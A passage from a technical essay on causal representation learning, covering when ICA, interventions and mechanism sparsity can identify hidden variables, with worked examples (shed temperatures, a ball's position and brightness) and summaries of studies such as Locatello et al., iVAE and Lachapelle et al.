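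We also can't recode the two variables as two independent yes-or-no variables without losing information. Apart from reordering the variables or swapping yes and no, there are only three possible pairs: "table" and "chair"; "table" and "exactly one of the two"; and "chair" and "exactly one of the two". Two yes-or-no variables are independent only if P(both) × P(neither) equals P(first only) × P(second only). These products are 0.151 and 0.004 for the first pair, 0.038 and 0.017 for the second, and 0.044 and 0.014 for the third, so none of the pairs is independent.

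### A linear model with two descriptions

Let z₁ be the temperature outdoors and z₂ the temperature in a shed, both measured as deviations from their averages. The shed gets heat from outside and from the machines in it:

z₁ = n₁
z₂ = 0.9z₁ + n₂

The noise variables n₁ (the weather) and n₂ (the heat from the machines) are independent and non-Gaussian, and each has a variance of one. The correlation between the two temperatures is 0.9/√1.81, or about 0.67. Suppose we see only the readings of two badly wired instruments, x₁ = z₁ + z₂ and x₂ = z₁ − z₂. In terms of the noise, these are

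x₁ = 1.9n₁ + n₂
x₂ = 0.1n₁ − n₂.

ICA can undo this kind of mixture, so by Comon's theorem it returns n₁ and n₂, up to order and scale. In terms of the temperatures, these are z₁ and z₂ − 0.9z₁. ICA therefore recovers the outdoor temperature, but returns the heat from the machines instead of the temperature in the shed.

For any number of variables, we can write the model as z = Bz + n and x = Gz, where the entry of B in row i and column j is the strength of the link from zⱼ to zᵢ. Moving Bz to the left gives (I − B)z = n, where I is the identity matrix. Since the graph has no cycles, I − B is invertible, so

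x = G(I − B)⁻¹n.

ICA estimates the product G(I − B)⁻¹, which does not determine G and B separately. *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2023) makes the same point about the inverse of this matrix. A mixing matrix G with the links in B explains the readings just as well as a mixing matrix G(I − B)⁻¹ with no links.

Any other acyclic graph fits the observations too. If B′ contains the links of the graph we choose, we can define the variables as z′ = (I − B′)⁻¹n and the mixing matrix as G′ = G(I − B)⁻¹(I − B′), and the product G′z′ is again x. *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions* (Zhang, Squires and colleagues, 2023) likewise shows that any causal graph can explain observations from a single undisturbed situation.

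The choice B′ = 0 has the fewest links, so a learner that selected only for sparsity would choose the empty graph, in which the variables are marginally independent. On such data, the sparsity assumption leads to the same variables as ICA, so it is not an alternative to the independence assumption.

Bengio's version of the sparsity assumption also requires most factors to be strong, and the empty graph has no factor that predicts one variable from another. But the strength of a link depends on the choice of variables, just as its existence does. If we replace z₂ with w = z₂ + 99.1z₁, then w = 100z₁ + n₂, and its correlation with z₁ is above 0.9999. A learner rewarded for strong links would therefore tend towards variables that almost duplicate each other.

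The empty graph fits only if the mixing function can reproduce the effect of the links. Suppose the mixing is linear but z₂ = z₁² + n₂, with Gaussian noise. Then the noise n₂ = z₂ − z₁² is not a linear function of the readings, and no linear mixture of two independent variables can reproduce them. *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Purely Observational Data* (2024) gives guarantees for models of this kind, with nonlinear mechanisms, Gaussian noise and linear mixing. This exception doesn't help with photographs, because a nonlinear mixing function can include the square as well, and the empty graph fits again.

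### Cutting the link

Suppose someone now carries out a perfect intervention by insulating the shed so well that its temperature depends only on the machines, which makes z₂ = n₂. The old ICA coordinates, u₁ = z₁ and u₂ = z₂ − 0.9z₁, were independent before the intervention. Now u₂ = n₂ − 0.9n₁, which has a variance of 1.81 and a covariance of −0.9 with u₁. The correlation between u₁ and u₂ is therefore −0.9/√1.81, or about −0.67.

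Running ICA again on the new readings returns z₁ and z₂. But no single linear transformation gives independent outputs in both situations, because by Comon's theorem each situation has only one such transformation, and the two differ. The temperatures are the same variables before and after, and only the mechanism for z₂ has changed.

This seems to favour the causal description, but there is a catch. In the old ICA coordinates, too, only one mechanism has changed:

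| Description | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Temperatures | z₁ = n₁, z₂ = 0.9z₁ + n₂ | z₁ = n₁, z₂ = n₂ |
| Old ICA coordinates | u₁ = n₁, u₂ = n₂ | u₁ = n₁, u₂ = −0.9u₁ + n₂ |

The insulation removes a link between the temperatures and adds one between the ICA coordinates. Each description has a link in one situation and none in the other, so a learner can't choose between them by counting links or changed mechanisms.

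Infinitely many other descriptions also have one mechanism that changes. For any number c, let w = z₂ − cz₁. Then w = (0.9 − c)z₁ + n₂ before the insulation and w = −cz₁ + n₂ after it. Setting c = 0 gives the temperature in the shed, and setting c = 0.9 gives the old ICA coordinate. Zhang and colleagues point out that if interventions may be soft, adding a cause to its effect always gives another valid explanation.

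We can break the tie if we know that the intervention was perfect, because the link must then be zero afterwards. This gives c = 0, so w is the temperature in the shed. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) defines interventions using a weaker rule, that they never give a variable new causes. This rule excludes the old ICA coordinates, but it allows c = 0.5, for which the link changes from 0.4 to −0.5.

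We also have to know which situation is undisturbed. An analyst who thought sheds are naturally insulated, and that someone had made this one leaky, would describe the change in reverse. If this analyst also believed the intervention was perfect, the link would have to be zero in the leaky shed, which gives c = 0.9 and the ICA coordinates. Buchholz and colleagues assume the learner knows which data are undisturbed, although they expect their theory could work without this assumption.

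An analyst who wrongly assumes that an intervention was perfect will recover the wrong variables. If the insulation only reduces the link from 0.9 to 0.2, an analyst who assumes that it cut the link will choose c = 0.2 and recover z₂ − 0.2z₁ instead of z₂. Jin and Syrgkanis doubt that researchers can often rely on perfect interventions. It is unclear how to act on exactly one hidden variable before knowing what the variables are, and completely removing the influence of its causes may be impossible.

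### Why a shift is not enough

Suppose that instead of insulating the shed, someone leaves an extra heater on, which adds 3 to n₂. Now z₂ = 0.9z₁ + n₂ + 3 and u₂ = n₂ + 3. One mechanism changes in each description, but the ICA coordinates stay independent, so the same ICA transformation works in both situations. The description without links fits the data from both, and we would again choose it if we preferred fewer links. A change in the variance of n₂ wouldn't rule it out either.

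Buchholz and colleagues call such changes pure noise interventions, and show that any causal graph is compatible with the data if all the interventions are of this type. Even the direction of an arrow can remain unknown. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, z₁ = n₁ and z₂ = z₁ + n₂, and one experiment shifts n₁ while another shifts n₂. If v₁ = z₂ and v₂ = z₂ − z₁, then v₂ = n₂ and v₁ = v₂ + n₁. The arrow now runs from the second variable to the first, but each experiment still changes exactly one mechanism.

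This matters in practice because some laboratory methods work more like the heater than the insulation. For example, Zhang and colleagues model artificial gene activation as a shift. To recover a graph from such soft interventions, they have to assume that no linear combination of variables cancels an intervention's effect, as z₂ − z₁ does here. The linear model in the example violates this assumption, though many nonlinear models satisfy it.

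### What the noise variables lose

Rewriting a model in terms of its noise variables makes the factor graph over those variables as sparse as possible, since every factor contains a single variable. Goyal and Bengio's claim that the graph becomes dense is therefore wrong if taken literally. The links between the original variables remain, but they are now in the mixing function.

A row of ten rooms, in which each room has one thermometer and warms only the next room, can be described with either dependent or independent variables. If the variables are the room temperatures, there are nine links between them and one from each temperature to its own thermometer, for a total of 19. If the variables are the separate sources of heat in the rooms, they have no links to one another, but the source in the first room affects all ten thermometers, the source in the second affects nine, and so on, for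 a total of 55. A learner that minimized the total number of links, including those to the observations, would therefore choose the temperatures.

Moran and Aragam describe methods that use a related assumption, that every hidden variable has anchor features, which are observations that depend on that variable alone. Each of the ten temperatures has an anchor feature, its own thermometer, but the only heat source with one is in the first room. These methods fail when every observation depends on every variable, as with the two badly wired instruments.

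The claim about changes is partly right. For shifts, the noise variables are actually the more local description. A heater in the first room changes the temperature in all ten rooms but changes only one heat source. Cutting links is different. Take the first three rooms, with links of strength 0.9, and insulate the third from the second. Its old noise coordinate becomes

u₃ = z₃ − 0.9z₂ = n₃ − 0.81u₁ − 0.9u₂.

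Insulating the third room changes only one mechanism, but it gives u₃ two causes, u₁ and u₂, and removes one link between the temperatures. If we insulate the second room instead, u₂ gains a link from u₁. A single graph that covers all three situations (undisturbed, third room insulated, second room insulated) needs three links between the noise coordinates but only two between the temperatures. With ten rooms, insulated one at a time, it needs 45 links between the noise coordinates but only nine between the temperatures.

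A preference for sparse graphs can therefore rule out the noise variables, but only if there are several situations in which links were cut and we count the links in one graph that covers all of those situations. Even then, it doesn't determine every variable, because replacing z₃ with z₃ + z₂ still leaves two links in the three-room graph.

Whether the noise variables have names depends on the example. "Heat from the machines" is as ordinary a phrase as "temperature in the shed", and some people would say it better explains why the shed is hot. But a noise variable includes everything that the direct causes leave out. In a real shed, that would be the machines, the people, the open door and the sun on the roof, and no single name covers them all. The random number that decides whether a room has a chair has no obvious name either.

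### When the causal variables are observed

ICA plays a different role if we have working thermometers outdoors and in the shed, and only want to know which temperature affects the other. In *A Linear Non-Gaussian Acyclic Model for Causal Discovery*, Shimizu, Hoyer and colleagues (2006) solve this problem with a method called LiNGAM. They assume that the mechanisms are linear, the graph has no cycles, the noise variables are independent and non-Gaussian, and the observed variables have no hidden common causes.

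We can find the direction of the arrow by checking whether the prediction error is independent of the predictor. Correlations aren't enough, because an arrow either way can reproduce them. If we predict the temperature outdoors from the temperature in the shed, the best linear prediction is about 0.50z₂, which leaves an error of 0.55n₁ − 0.50n₂. This error is uncorrelated with z₂, but the error and z₂ both contain n₁ and n₂, so by the Darmois–Skitovich theorem they can't be independent unless the noise is Gaussian. Predicting in the correct direction leaves the error n₂, which is independent of z₁.

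LiNGAM finds the direction from the output of ICA. Because we observe the variables directly, G = I and x = (I − B)⁻¹n. The matrix I − B turns the observations back into noise, and it contains the graph. ICA returns its rows in an unknown order and with unknown scales. In the example, ICA might return −1.8x₁ + 2x₂ and 3x₁, which correspond to the rows (−1.8, 2) and (3, 0).

We first put the rows in the right order. Each variable appears in its own equation, so the first row must have a non-zero first entry and the second row a non-zero second entry. The row (3, 0) can't be second, so we swap the rows. We then divide each row by its diagonal entry, which gives (1, 0) and (−0.9, 1). Subtracting this matrix from I leaves one non-zero entry, 0.9, which is the link from the outdoor temperature to the shed temperature.

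Shimizu and colleagues prove that when the graph has no cycles, exactly one order of the rows leaves no zeros on the diagonal. With real data, the estimates are never exactly zero, so their algorithm looks for the order that best avoids small diagonal entries.

The same steps fail on the badly wired instruments. ICA returns rows proportional to (0.5, 0.5) and (0.05, −0.95), which contain no zeros. Rescaling them gives a link of −1 from x₂ to x₁ and a link of about 0.05 from x₁ to x₂. These links form a cycle, and swapping the rows also produces a cycle, so the analyst can at least see that the model is wrong. Shimizu and colleagues caution that a good fit would not prove a model right, and that only controlled experiments can verify it.

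LiNGAM combines independent noise variables with dependent causal variables. The two assumptions conflict only when we apply both to the same variables. ICA finds the noise variables, and we can turn the result into a graph because we already know which quantities are the causal variables.

In *Causal learning with the invariance principle*, Montagna and Locatello (2026) extend this approach to nonlinear mechanisms. They treat a structural causal model as an ICA model with one extra restriction. When the variables are listed with causes before effects, each noise variable can affect only its own observed variable and those after it. The learner also gets data from two further environments with the same mechanisms but different noise distributions. Montagna and Locatello prove that two such environments are enough to identify the graph, however many variables it has. Their conditions include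 an invertible map from the noise to the observations, no hidden common causes, and sufficiently different environments.

We couldn't learn anything about the link between the hidden temperatures from changes in the noise alone. Such changes are informative here because the causal variables are fixed in advance, so the learner can't remove the arrows by redefining them.

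## What the independence assumption recovers from nonlinear and correlated data

Comon's theorem guarantees a unique answer only if the mixing is linear, and in photographs it is not. When a bright ball crosses a dark picture, each pixel on its path lights up and then goes dark, so no pixel's value is proportional to the ball's position. If the mixing can be any smooth invertible function, many sets of independent variables explain the same observations.

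### How to make any variables independent

Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that any continuous variables, however dependent, can be transformed into independent ones, and that the transformation can leave one of the original variables unchanged apart from stretching. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) restates the result.

The two microphone recordings, x₁ and x₂, each contain both voices. We keep x₁ and replace each value of x₂ with its rank among the values of x₂ that occur with the same x₁. A rank of 0.7, for example, means that 70 per cent of those values are lower. The ranks are spread evenly from 0 to 1 for every value of x₁, so the rank is independent of x₁. This step loses no information, because x₁ and the rank together determine x₂.

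If independence were enough to identify the original voices, the first recording would count as one of them. If we had started with x₂, the second recording would count as one instead. Khemakhem and colleagues call this conclusion absurd. Linear ICA avoids it because it allows only weighted sums of the recordings, and the rank is generally not a weighted sum.

### A false answer in three steps

We could try to exclude such solutions by specifying the distribution of each variable as well, but this doesn't help. Suppose pictures show a ball, z₁ is its horizontal position and z₂ is its brightness. Both are uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of each other. We can build a rival pair, t₁ and t₂, as follows:

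1. Turn each variable into a standard Gaussian: a₁ = Φ⁻¹(z₁) and a₂ = Φ⁻¹(z₂), where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below a.
2. Rotate the pair by 45 degrees: b₁ = (a₁ + a₂)/√2 and b₂ = (a₂ − a₁)/√2.
3. Turn the results back into uniform variables: t₁ = Φ(b₁) and t₂ = Φ(b₂).

A rotation leaves independent standard Gaussians independent and standard, so t₁ and t₂ are also independent and uniform. But each of them depends on both position and brightness:

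| Position, brightness | After step 1 | After step 2 | Rival variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| 0.9, 0.5 | 1.28, 0 | 0.91, −0.91 | 0.82, 0.18 |
| 0.5, 0.9 | 0, 1.28 | 0.91, 0.91 | 0.82, 0.82 |
| 0.9, 0.9 | 1.28, 1.28 | 1.81, 0 | 0.97, 0.50 |

Moving the ball from 0.5 to 0.9 without changing its brightness changes both t₁ and t₂. Since every step is reversible, a mixing function can undo the three steps and then draw the ball, which gives exactly the same pictures. Other angles give other pairs of variables that also work, so there are infinitely many such pairs.

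In the earlier example of two uniform sources, an analyst could find the right rotation because a tilted square looks different from an upright one. Here the three steps only move points around inside an upright square, which stays evenly filled.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, use this construction to prove a theorem for two or more independent variables with any continuous distributions. The first step uses each variable's own distribution, and an orthogonal matrix without zeros replaces the rotation, so every new variable depends on every old one. A program given only the observations can't tell the two explanations apart, even with infinite data, as *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out. If its representation is disentangled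 under one explanation, it is entangled under the other.

The theorem still allows some attempts to succeed. A neural network may learn the right pair, position and brightness, because drawing a ball from them is easier to learn than drawing it from t₁ and t₂. But then it succeeds because the functions it learns most easily suit the data, not because the variables are independent.

### More than 12,000 models

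Locatello and colleagues also tested how reliable those preferences were. They trained six kinds of variational autoencoder, including the β-VAE, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, on seven sets of images with known factors. They used six penalty strengths for each method and 50 random seeds for each combination, for a total of 12,600 models. All had the same network architecture. The factors in these image sets vary independently, so the tests favoured methods that assume independence.

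The method alone explained 37 per cent of the variance in the models' disentanglement scores on average, and the method and the strength of its penalty together explained 59 per cent. The remaining 41 per cent came from the random seed, so a run with a poor setting and a lucky seed could beat one with a good setting and an unlucky seed.

The scores can't help users recognise the good runs, because calculating them requires the true factors that users are trying to discover. Quantities that a user can compute, such as the reconstruction error, had no consistent relationship with disentanglement. Locatello and colleagues also tried choosing the settings that worked best on one data set and using them on another. The result matched or beat a randomly chosen model in 59 per cent of trials, or 55 per cent if the measure of disentanglement changed too, compared with about half for random choice.

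The penalties usually apply to codes sampled from the encoder's distribution for an image, but researchers generally use the mean of that distribution as the representation. Stronger penalties made the dimensions of the sampled codes less dependent on each other, but usually made the dimensions of the mean more dependent. DIP-VAE-I avoided this by directly penalising correlations between the dimensions of the mean.

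The experiment used small networks and methods from 2017 and 2018. Newer networks may have more useful inductive biases, but the theorem still applies to them because it doesn't depend on a network's size or how it learns.

### Training on correlated factors

The factors may not be independent. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, give the example of height and foot length. We can imagine either changing without the other, but they are correlated in photographs of people.

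Correlation between the factors makes the problem worse. When the factors are independent, a wrong answer fits the data as well as the right one, but when they are correlated, a model whose variables are independent fits better if it gets the factors wrong. If such a model had one variable for height and another for foot length, it would generate too many short people with long feet. Träuble and colleagues prove that a model with independent variables can match the true distribution of images only if those variables are entangled.

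For example, suppose height and foot length are jointly Gaussian, each with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Their sum has variance 3.6, their difference has variance 0.4, and the sum and difference are independent. A model with one variable for overall size and another for foot length relative to height can therefore fit the data perfectly.

To see whether networks behave this way, Träuble and colleagues trained 4,260 models. Of these, 2,880 used the same six methods as before, without labels. The researchers correlated one pair of factors in each data set with the formula that Roth and colleagues later used, which concentrates the combinations around a straight line. A smaller σ means a stronger correlation. The table gives their measure of how hard it is to separate two factors in the learned code, where lower is better:

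| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation | Other pairs, σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D: object size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| dSprites: orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D: two movements of a robot arm | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The effect was large in Shapes3D. Typically, one coordinate followed the line, so size and angle changed together, and another followed the direction across it, much like the sum and difference of height and foot length. The pattern was the same in the other two data sets, but the differences were small, partly because their factors were harder to separate even without a correlation.

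One Shapes3D model had learned both size and angle but entangled them by encoding them along the wrong axes. It still correctly reconstructed images with combinations of size and angle that had essentially no chance of appearing in training, and its codes for these images extended the grid formed by the codes for familiar images.

A few labels can therefore remove much of the entanglement. Träuble and colleagues used linear regression to predict the true size and angle from the two entangled coordinates. With 100 labelled images, the score for the strongest correlation fell from 0.38 to 0.17. With 10,000 labels, it fell only to 0.15, still about twice the figure for other pairs. Linear regression also failed in some cases, such as when a factor was a colour with no natural order.

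Paired examples worked better and needed no labels. Each pair of images differed in one factor, but the factor wasn't labeled. The program encoded both images, estimated which coordinates had changed, and made the remaining coordinates the same for both. The resulting models often had a perfect disentanglement score, however strong the correlation, even though the pairs also followed the correlation, so a change in size at a given angle was usually small.

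The repair is a problem for the independence assumption because it relies on the knowledge that only one factor has changed to identify the factors. This is much closer to Goyal and Bengio's assumption of sparse changes. In the experiment, however, the researchers constructed the pairs so that nothing else changed. Neighbouring frames of a video are a more natural source of pairs, but several factors may change at once.

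Träuble and colleagues give two reasons for separating height from foot length, even though "overall size" could also be defended as a good variable for the models to find. First, the correlation may change. A model trained on people of one age and sex may have to deal with others, for whom height and foot length are related differently. Second, some decisions should not depend on a protected attribute such as sex. If a coordinate mixes that attribute with another factor, a decision based on the other factor may depend on the attribute too.

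### Independence once something else is fixed

ICA researchers had started to answer the 1999 result before either of these experiments. Their newer methods use an additional observed variable u, such as the time of a measurement or a label, and assume that the hidden variables are independent once u is fixed:

p(z₁, …, zₙ | u) = p(z₁ | u) × … × p(zₙ | u).

The distributions of the hidden variables have to change with u, while the mixing function stays the same. A false solution then has to produce independent variables for every value of u, which is much harder than for just one.

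In an example from Khemakhem and colleagues, z₁ and z₂ are Gaussian with a mean of zero and variances of u and u². Suppose we have data for three values of u, and someone proposes the rotated variables (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₂ − z₁)/√2 instead:

| u | Variance of z₁ | Variance of z₂ | Correlation between the rotated variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 0.50 |

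At u = 1 the data form a round cloud, and the rotated variables are as independent as the true ones. At the other two values the cloud is longer along z₂, so the rotated variables are correlated and we can reject them.

Nonlinear rivals fail too. The density of an observation x equals the density of the hidden values behind it multiplied by a factor for how much the mixing function stretches or squeezes space at that point. This factor is the same for every u, so it cancels if we compare two conditions:

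log p(x | u = 2) − log p(x | u = 1) = (1/4)z₁² + (3/8)z₂² + constant
log p(x | u = 3) − log p(x | u = 1) = (1/3)z₁² + (4/9)z₂² + constant.

The left-hand sides involve only observed quantities, so any two models that fit the data must agree on them. The right-hand sides are not multiples of each other, so together they determine z₁² and z₂². The learner doesn't know the coefficients, so this shows only that a learned variable t₁ satisfies t₁² = αz₁² + βz₂² for some nonnegative α and β. If both were positive, the right-hand side would be zero only when z₁ and z₂ are both zero, but t₁ is zero along a whole curve of values of z₁ and z₂. Therefore α or β must be zero, and t₁ depends on a single true variable.

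If z₁ and z₂ had equal variances under every condition, both equations would contain only the sum z₁² + z₂², and a rotation would remain possible. So u has to affect the hidden variables in sufficiently different ways. Khemakhem and colleagues state this for distributions of the form

log p(zᵢ | u) = log Qᵢ(zᵢ) + Σⱼ λᵢⱼ(u)Tᵢⱼ(zᵢ) − log Zᵢ(u).

The sum has k terms, each a fixed function Tᵢⱼ multiplied by a weight λᵢⱼ that depends on u. Zᵢ makes the probabilities add up to one. In the example, k = 1, T is the square of the variable and λ is −1/(2 × variance). With n hidden variables, there are nk weights, and the learner needs nk + 1 conditions. Subtracting the weights in one condition from those in each of the others gives nk lists of differences, which must be linearly independent. Ten Gaussian variables whose means and variances both change have k = 2, so the learner would need at least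 21 conditions.

Under some further smoothness conditions, this is enough to recover the variables up to their order and an invertible transformation of each one. But a shift alone isn't always enough, as with the heater in the shed. If the variables are Gaussian with fixed variances and only their means change, the data still don't rule out a rotation of the variables.

### Learning from time and labels

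*Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA* (Hyvärinen and Morioka, 2016) turned this idea into a practical method. The method cuts a recording into segments and trains a neural network to tell which segment each data point came from. To classify the points as well as possible, the network has to learn how the density of the data differs between segments, which is the quantity on the left of the two equations above. The method then discards the classifier, keeps the network's last hidden layer, and runs linear ICA on it to remove the remaining linear mixing.

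On artificial mixtures of 20 sources, the method recovered the sources reasonably well when the mixing was nonlinear, while the alternatives failed. Recovery improved with more segments and worsened as the mixing became more nonlinear. Hyvärinen and Morioka also trained networks on magnetic brain recordings from nine resting volunteers. In recordings from another session with these volunteers, the learned features distinguished sounds, pictures, touch and rest better than the features from other methods did. This is evidence that the features are useful, but it can't show that the method recovered the true sources in the brain, because nobody knows what those sources are.

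Khemakhem and colleagues' identifiable VAE (iVAE) replaces the fixed prior of an ordinary VAE with one that depends on u. It also allows noise and fewer hidden variables than observed ones. In a test with five hidden variables and 40 segments, its learned variables had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true ones. The ordinary VAE, β-VAE and β-TCVAE all failed on the same data. Only iVAE received the segment labels, which makes the comparison somewhat unequal, but the theory requires those labels.

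Khemakhem and colleagues also found a weakness in time-contrastive learning. If one source has a very different average in each segment, the classifier can tell the segments apart using that source alone and need not learn to separate the others. They originally claimed that their own theory covered discrete observations, but withdrew the claim after finding an error in the proof. Their experiments suggest that recovery may still be possible in that case.

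### Dependent overall

These methods no longer assume marginal independence. Suppose half of a population are children and half are adults, and that height and foot length are independent within each group. If both averages differ between the groups by four times the standard deviation within a group, the correlation in the whole population is 0.8. A model that assumes marginal independence would have to mix the two variables, but one that is given people's ages can keep them separate. It would need at least five age groups rather than two, because the theorem requires that many for two variables with changing means and variances.

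The dependence between tables and chairs counts against the simple assumption but not, by itself, against modern nonlinear ICA, because the dependence disappears once the type of room is fixed. (The theorem would not apply directly to this example, as it requires continuous hidden variables.) The conditional assumption also describes a sparse factor graph in Bengio's sense, since each factor contains only u and one hidden variable.

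It is still a strong assumption, because u has to account for all the dependence. Age is not enough, for example, because taller adults tend to have longer feet. Direct causal links are a more basic problem. In the earlier example, the temperature outdoors affects the temperature in the shed, and fixing the month doesn't remove this link. Within each month, the independent variables are the weather and the heat from the machines. If their distributions change enough from month to month, the theorem guarantees that the learner will find a unique answer, but it will again consist of these noise variables rather than the temperatures.

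Practice has changed more slowly than theory. Wang and colleagues note that most models and measures of disentanglement still treat the underlying factors as statistically independent, but also describe newer methods that allow common causes or a causal graph.

### Recent alternatives

More recent work has also relaxed the conditional assumption. The concept modulation models of 2026, for example, let concepts stay correlated within each condition, but separating them fully still requires a further assumption, such as independence.

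Another approach is to restrict the mixing function. Matthes and colleagues survey many such restrictions, including one to functions that preserve small distances. That restriction would exclude the rival variables for the ball. Near a position of 0.9 and a brightness of 0.5, the three steps stretch small changes in position by a factor of about 1.5 and shrink small changes in brightness to about two thirds, so if the true mixing function preserved small distances, the rival's mixing function would not.

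The ball's mixing function doesn't preserve distances either. Moving a bright ball across a black background changes the pixels more than moving a dim one the same distance, and no choice of units for position and brightness can correct this. Another proposal, independent mechanism analysis, assumes statistical independence and also requires small changes in different variables to move the observation in perpendicular directions. Matthes and colleagues' criteria don't assume statistical independence, but requiring variables to affect separate pixels wouldn't help here, because position and brightness affect the same ones.

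## What sparse links and interventions allow a learner to recover

Goyal and Bengio argued that sparse links and sparse changes could help a learner find the right variables, but they didn't prove it. Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization*, proved that sparsity can be enough to find them for some kinds of data, including time series such as video. They name Bengio's hypothesis as an early inspiration and believe their proof is the first of its kind.

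### A tree, a robot and a ball

Their example is a video of a tree, a robot and a ball. Someone steers the robot by remote control, and the learner sees every frame and every command. The hidden variables are the horizontal positions of the three objects. The frame at time t is

x(t) = g(z(t)) + noise,

where the mixing function g is smooth and invertible. Each position depends on some of the earlier positions and commands, and once these are fixed, the three positions at time t are independent of one another. The links are:

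| | Tree's past | Robot's past | Ball's past | Command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree now | Yes | No | No | No |
| Robot now | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ball now | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The tree affects the robot and the ball because either can run into it. The robot affects the ball by pushing it.

The learner knows how many hidden variables there are. It fits the mixing function, the mechanisms and the graph together. If several models fit the data equally well, it keeps the one with the fewest links. Lachapelle and colleagues call this mechanism sparsity regularization. In practice, they train a variational autoencoder with a penalty on the number of links.

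### Why a wrong mixture adds links

Suppose a robot and a ball never meet. Their positions, R and B, follow

R(t) = 0.9R(t−1) + a(t−1) + noise
B(t) = 0.5B(t−1) + noise,

where a is the command and the two noise variables are independent and Gaussian with equal variance. This model has three links: one from the command and one from each object's past to its present. A learner might instead propose the sum S = R + B and the difference D = R − B. These follow

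S(t) = 0.7S(t−1) + 0.2D(t−1) + a(t−1) + noise
D(t) = 0.2S(t−1) + 0.7D(t−1) + a(t−1) + noise.

The new noise variables are also independent, because they are a rotated and rescaled version of the old ones. The sum and difference therefore fit the video just as well. Nonlinear ICA can't rule them out, because the variables are Gaussian and only their means change, not their variances. But the new model has six links instead of three, so a learner that counts links will reject it.

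The general proof uses derivatives. Let v be the function that turns the learned variables into the true ones, and let J be its matrix of derivatives. If both models fit the data, differentiating the logarithm of the density once by the present variables and once by the commands gives

Ĥ = JᵀH.

H belongs to the true model and Ĥ to the learned one. Each has a row for every variable and a column for every command, with a zero wherever the command doesn't affect the variable. In the example, H has a non-zero entry for R and a zero for B. Because J mixes the two, both entries of Ĥ are non-zero, and the learned graph needs a link for each. If the learned graph has to be sparse, J has to be sparse too, so it mixes the variables less. A similar equation covers the links from past positions.

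Counting links can also lead a learner to choose the wrong variables. Suppose S and D are the true positions of two robots that react to each other, with the strengths 0.7 and 0.2 given above. Their half-sum and half-difference have only two links over time instead of four, so a learner that counted links would choose them. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample of this kind for linear mechanisms.

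The theorem excludes such cases by requiring the influence of the past to vary enough. In the 2021 version, a graph with four links over time needs at least four situations in which the link strengths differ in linearly independent ways. A linear system can't meet this requirement because its link strengths never change. Lachapelle and colleagues conjecture that realistic mechanisms are complex enough to meet the condition. That is plausible for collisions, where the robot affects the ball only when they touch. But a user can't check the condition in advance because it concerns hidden mechanisms.

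### Which variables stay mixed

Even if the learner finds the right graph, it may not be able to separate all the variables. Lachapelle and Lacoste-Julien (2022), in *Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity*, describe what remains mixed for any graph. The learner can separate all the variables if, for every variable i and every other variable j, at least one of these is true:

- A command affects i but not j.
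- The past of some variable affects i but not j.
- The past of i affects some variable that the past of j does not.

The tree, the robot and the ball pass this test. For example, the robot's past affects the robot but not the tree, and the tree's past affects the tree.

Now suppose the robot follows the ball, which adds a link from the ball's past to the robot. The robot and the ball then have the same causes and effects, apart from the command. Without a remote control, the learner can separate the tree's position from the other two but can't separate the robot's from the ball's, which is called partial disentanglement. With the remote control, one learned coordinate tracks the robot alone, because the command affects the robot and not the ball. The coordinate for the ball may still contain the robot's position, and removing the robot's position from it would require a command that affects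 only the ball.

A learner can separate variables even when each command affects more than one. For example, there might be three objects and three commands that each move a different pair. For any two objects, one command moves the first but not the second. The learner can then separate all three objects without being told which command moves which pair.

The learner has to prefer graphs with fewer links, but the true graph can have many and still meet these conditions, provided that its variables have different patterns of links. Lachapelle and colleagues prove that a graph always passes the test if every variable depends on its own past and no two variables have links in both directions. A graph of ten variables can do this with as many as 55 of the 100 possible links. If the ten variables instead form five pairs whose members affect each other, the graph has only 20 links, but the learner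 can't separate any variable from its partner. These results are encouraging for recovering human concepts, which may well have many links each but rarely have exactly the same ones.

The 2021 experiments used artificial data in which a random neural network produced 20 observed variables from ten hidden ones. With the right penalty on links, the method matched the true variables much better than its competitors, and without the penalty it did about as well as they did. Most competitors recovered the variables only up to a linear mixture. A procedure that needs no labels found a reasonable penalty strength, which matters because users of the older autoencoders had no way to recognize a good run. The penalty also helped, though less, on most data sets that broke one of the theorem's assumptions. It did not help when the influence of the past varied too little.

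### No effects within a time step

The proof relies on variables not affecting one another within a time step. If they did, a present variable would also appear in the mechanisms of other present variables, and a missing link from a command would no longer guarantee a zero in H.

Lachapelle and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that no cause acts instantly, so the assumption is reasonable if the time steps are short enough. It can fail if they are long. If a camera takes one picture a second, the robot can hit the ball across the room between two pictures, and the positions of the robot and the ball will then be dependent even when the previous picture is known.

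For separate photographs, which have no past, the assumption means the variables are independent once the command or condition is known. Nonlinear ICA uses the same conditional independence, and the 2021 paper presents its method as a new principle for nonlinear ICA. The theorem therefore combines the two rival assumptions by allowing sparse links between time steps but requiring independence within each one. It doesn't cover a photo collection in which tables and chairs occur together, unless the known conditions explain why they do.

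### Interventions on one variable at a time

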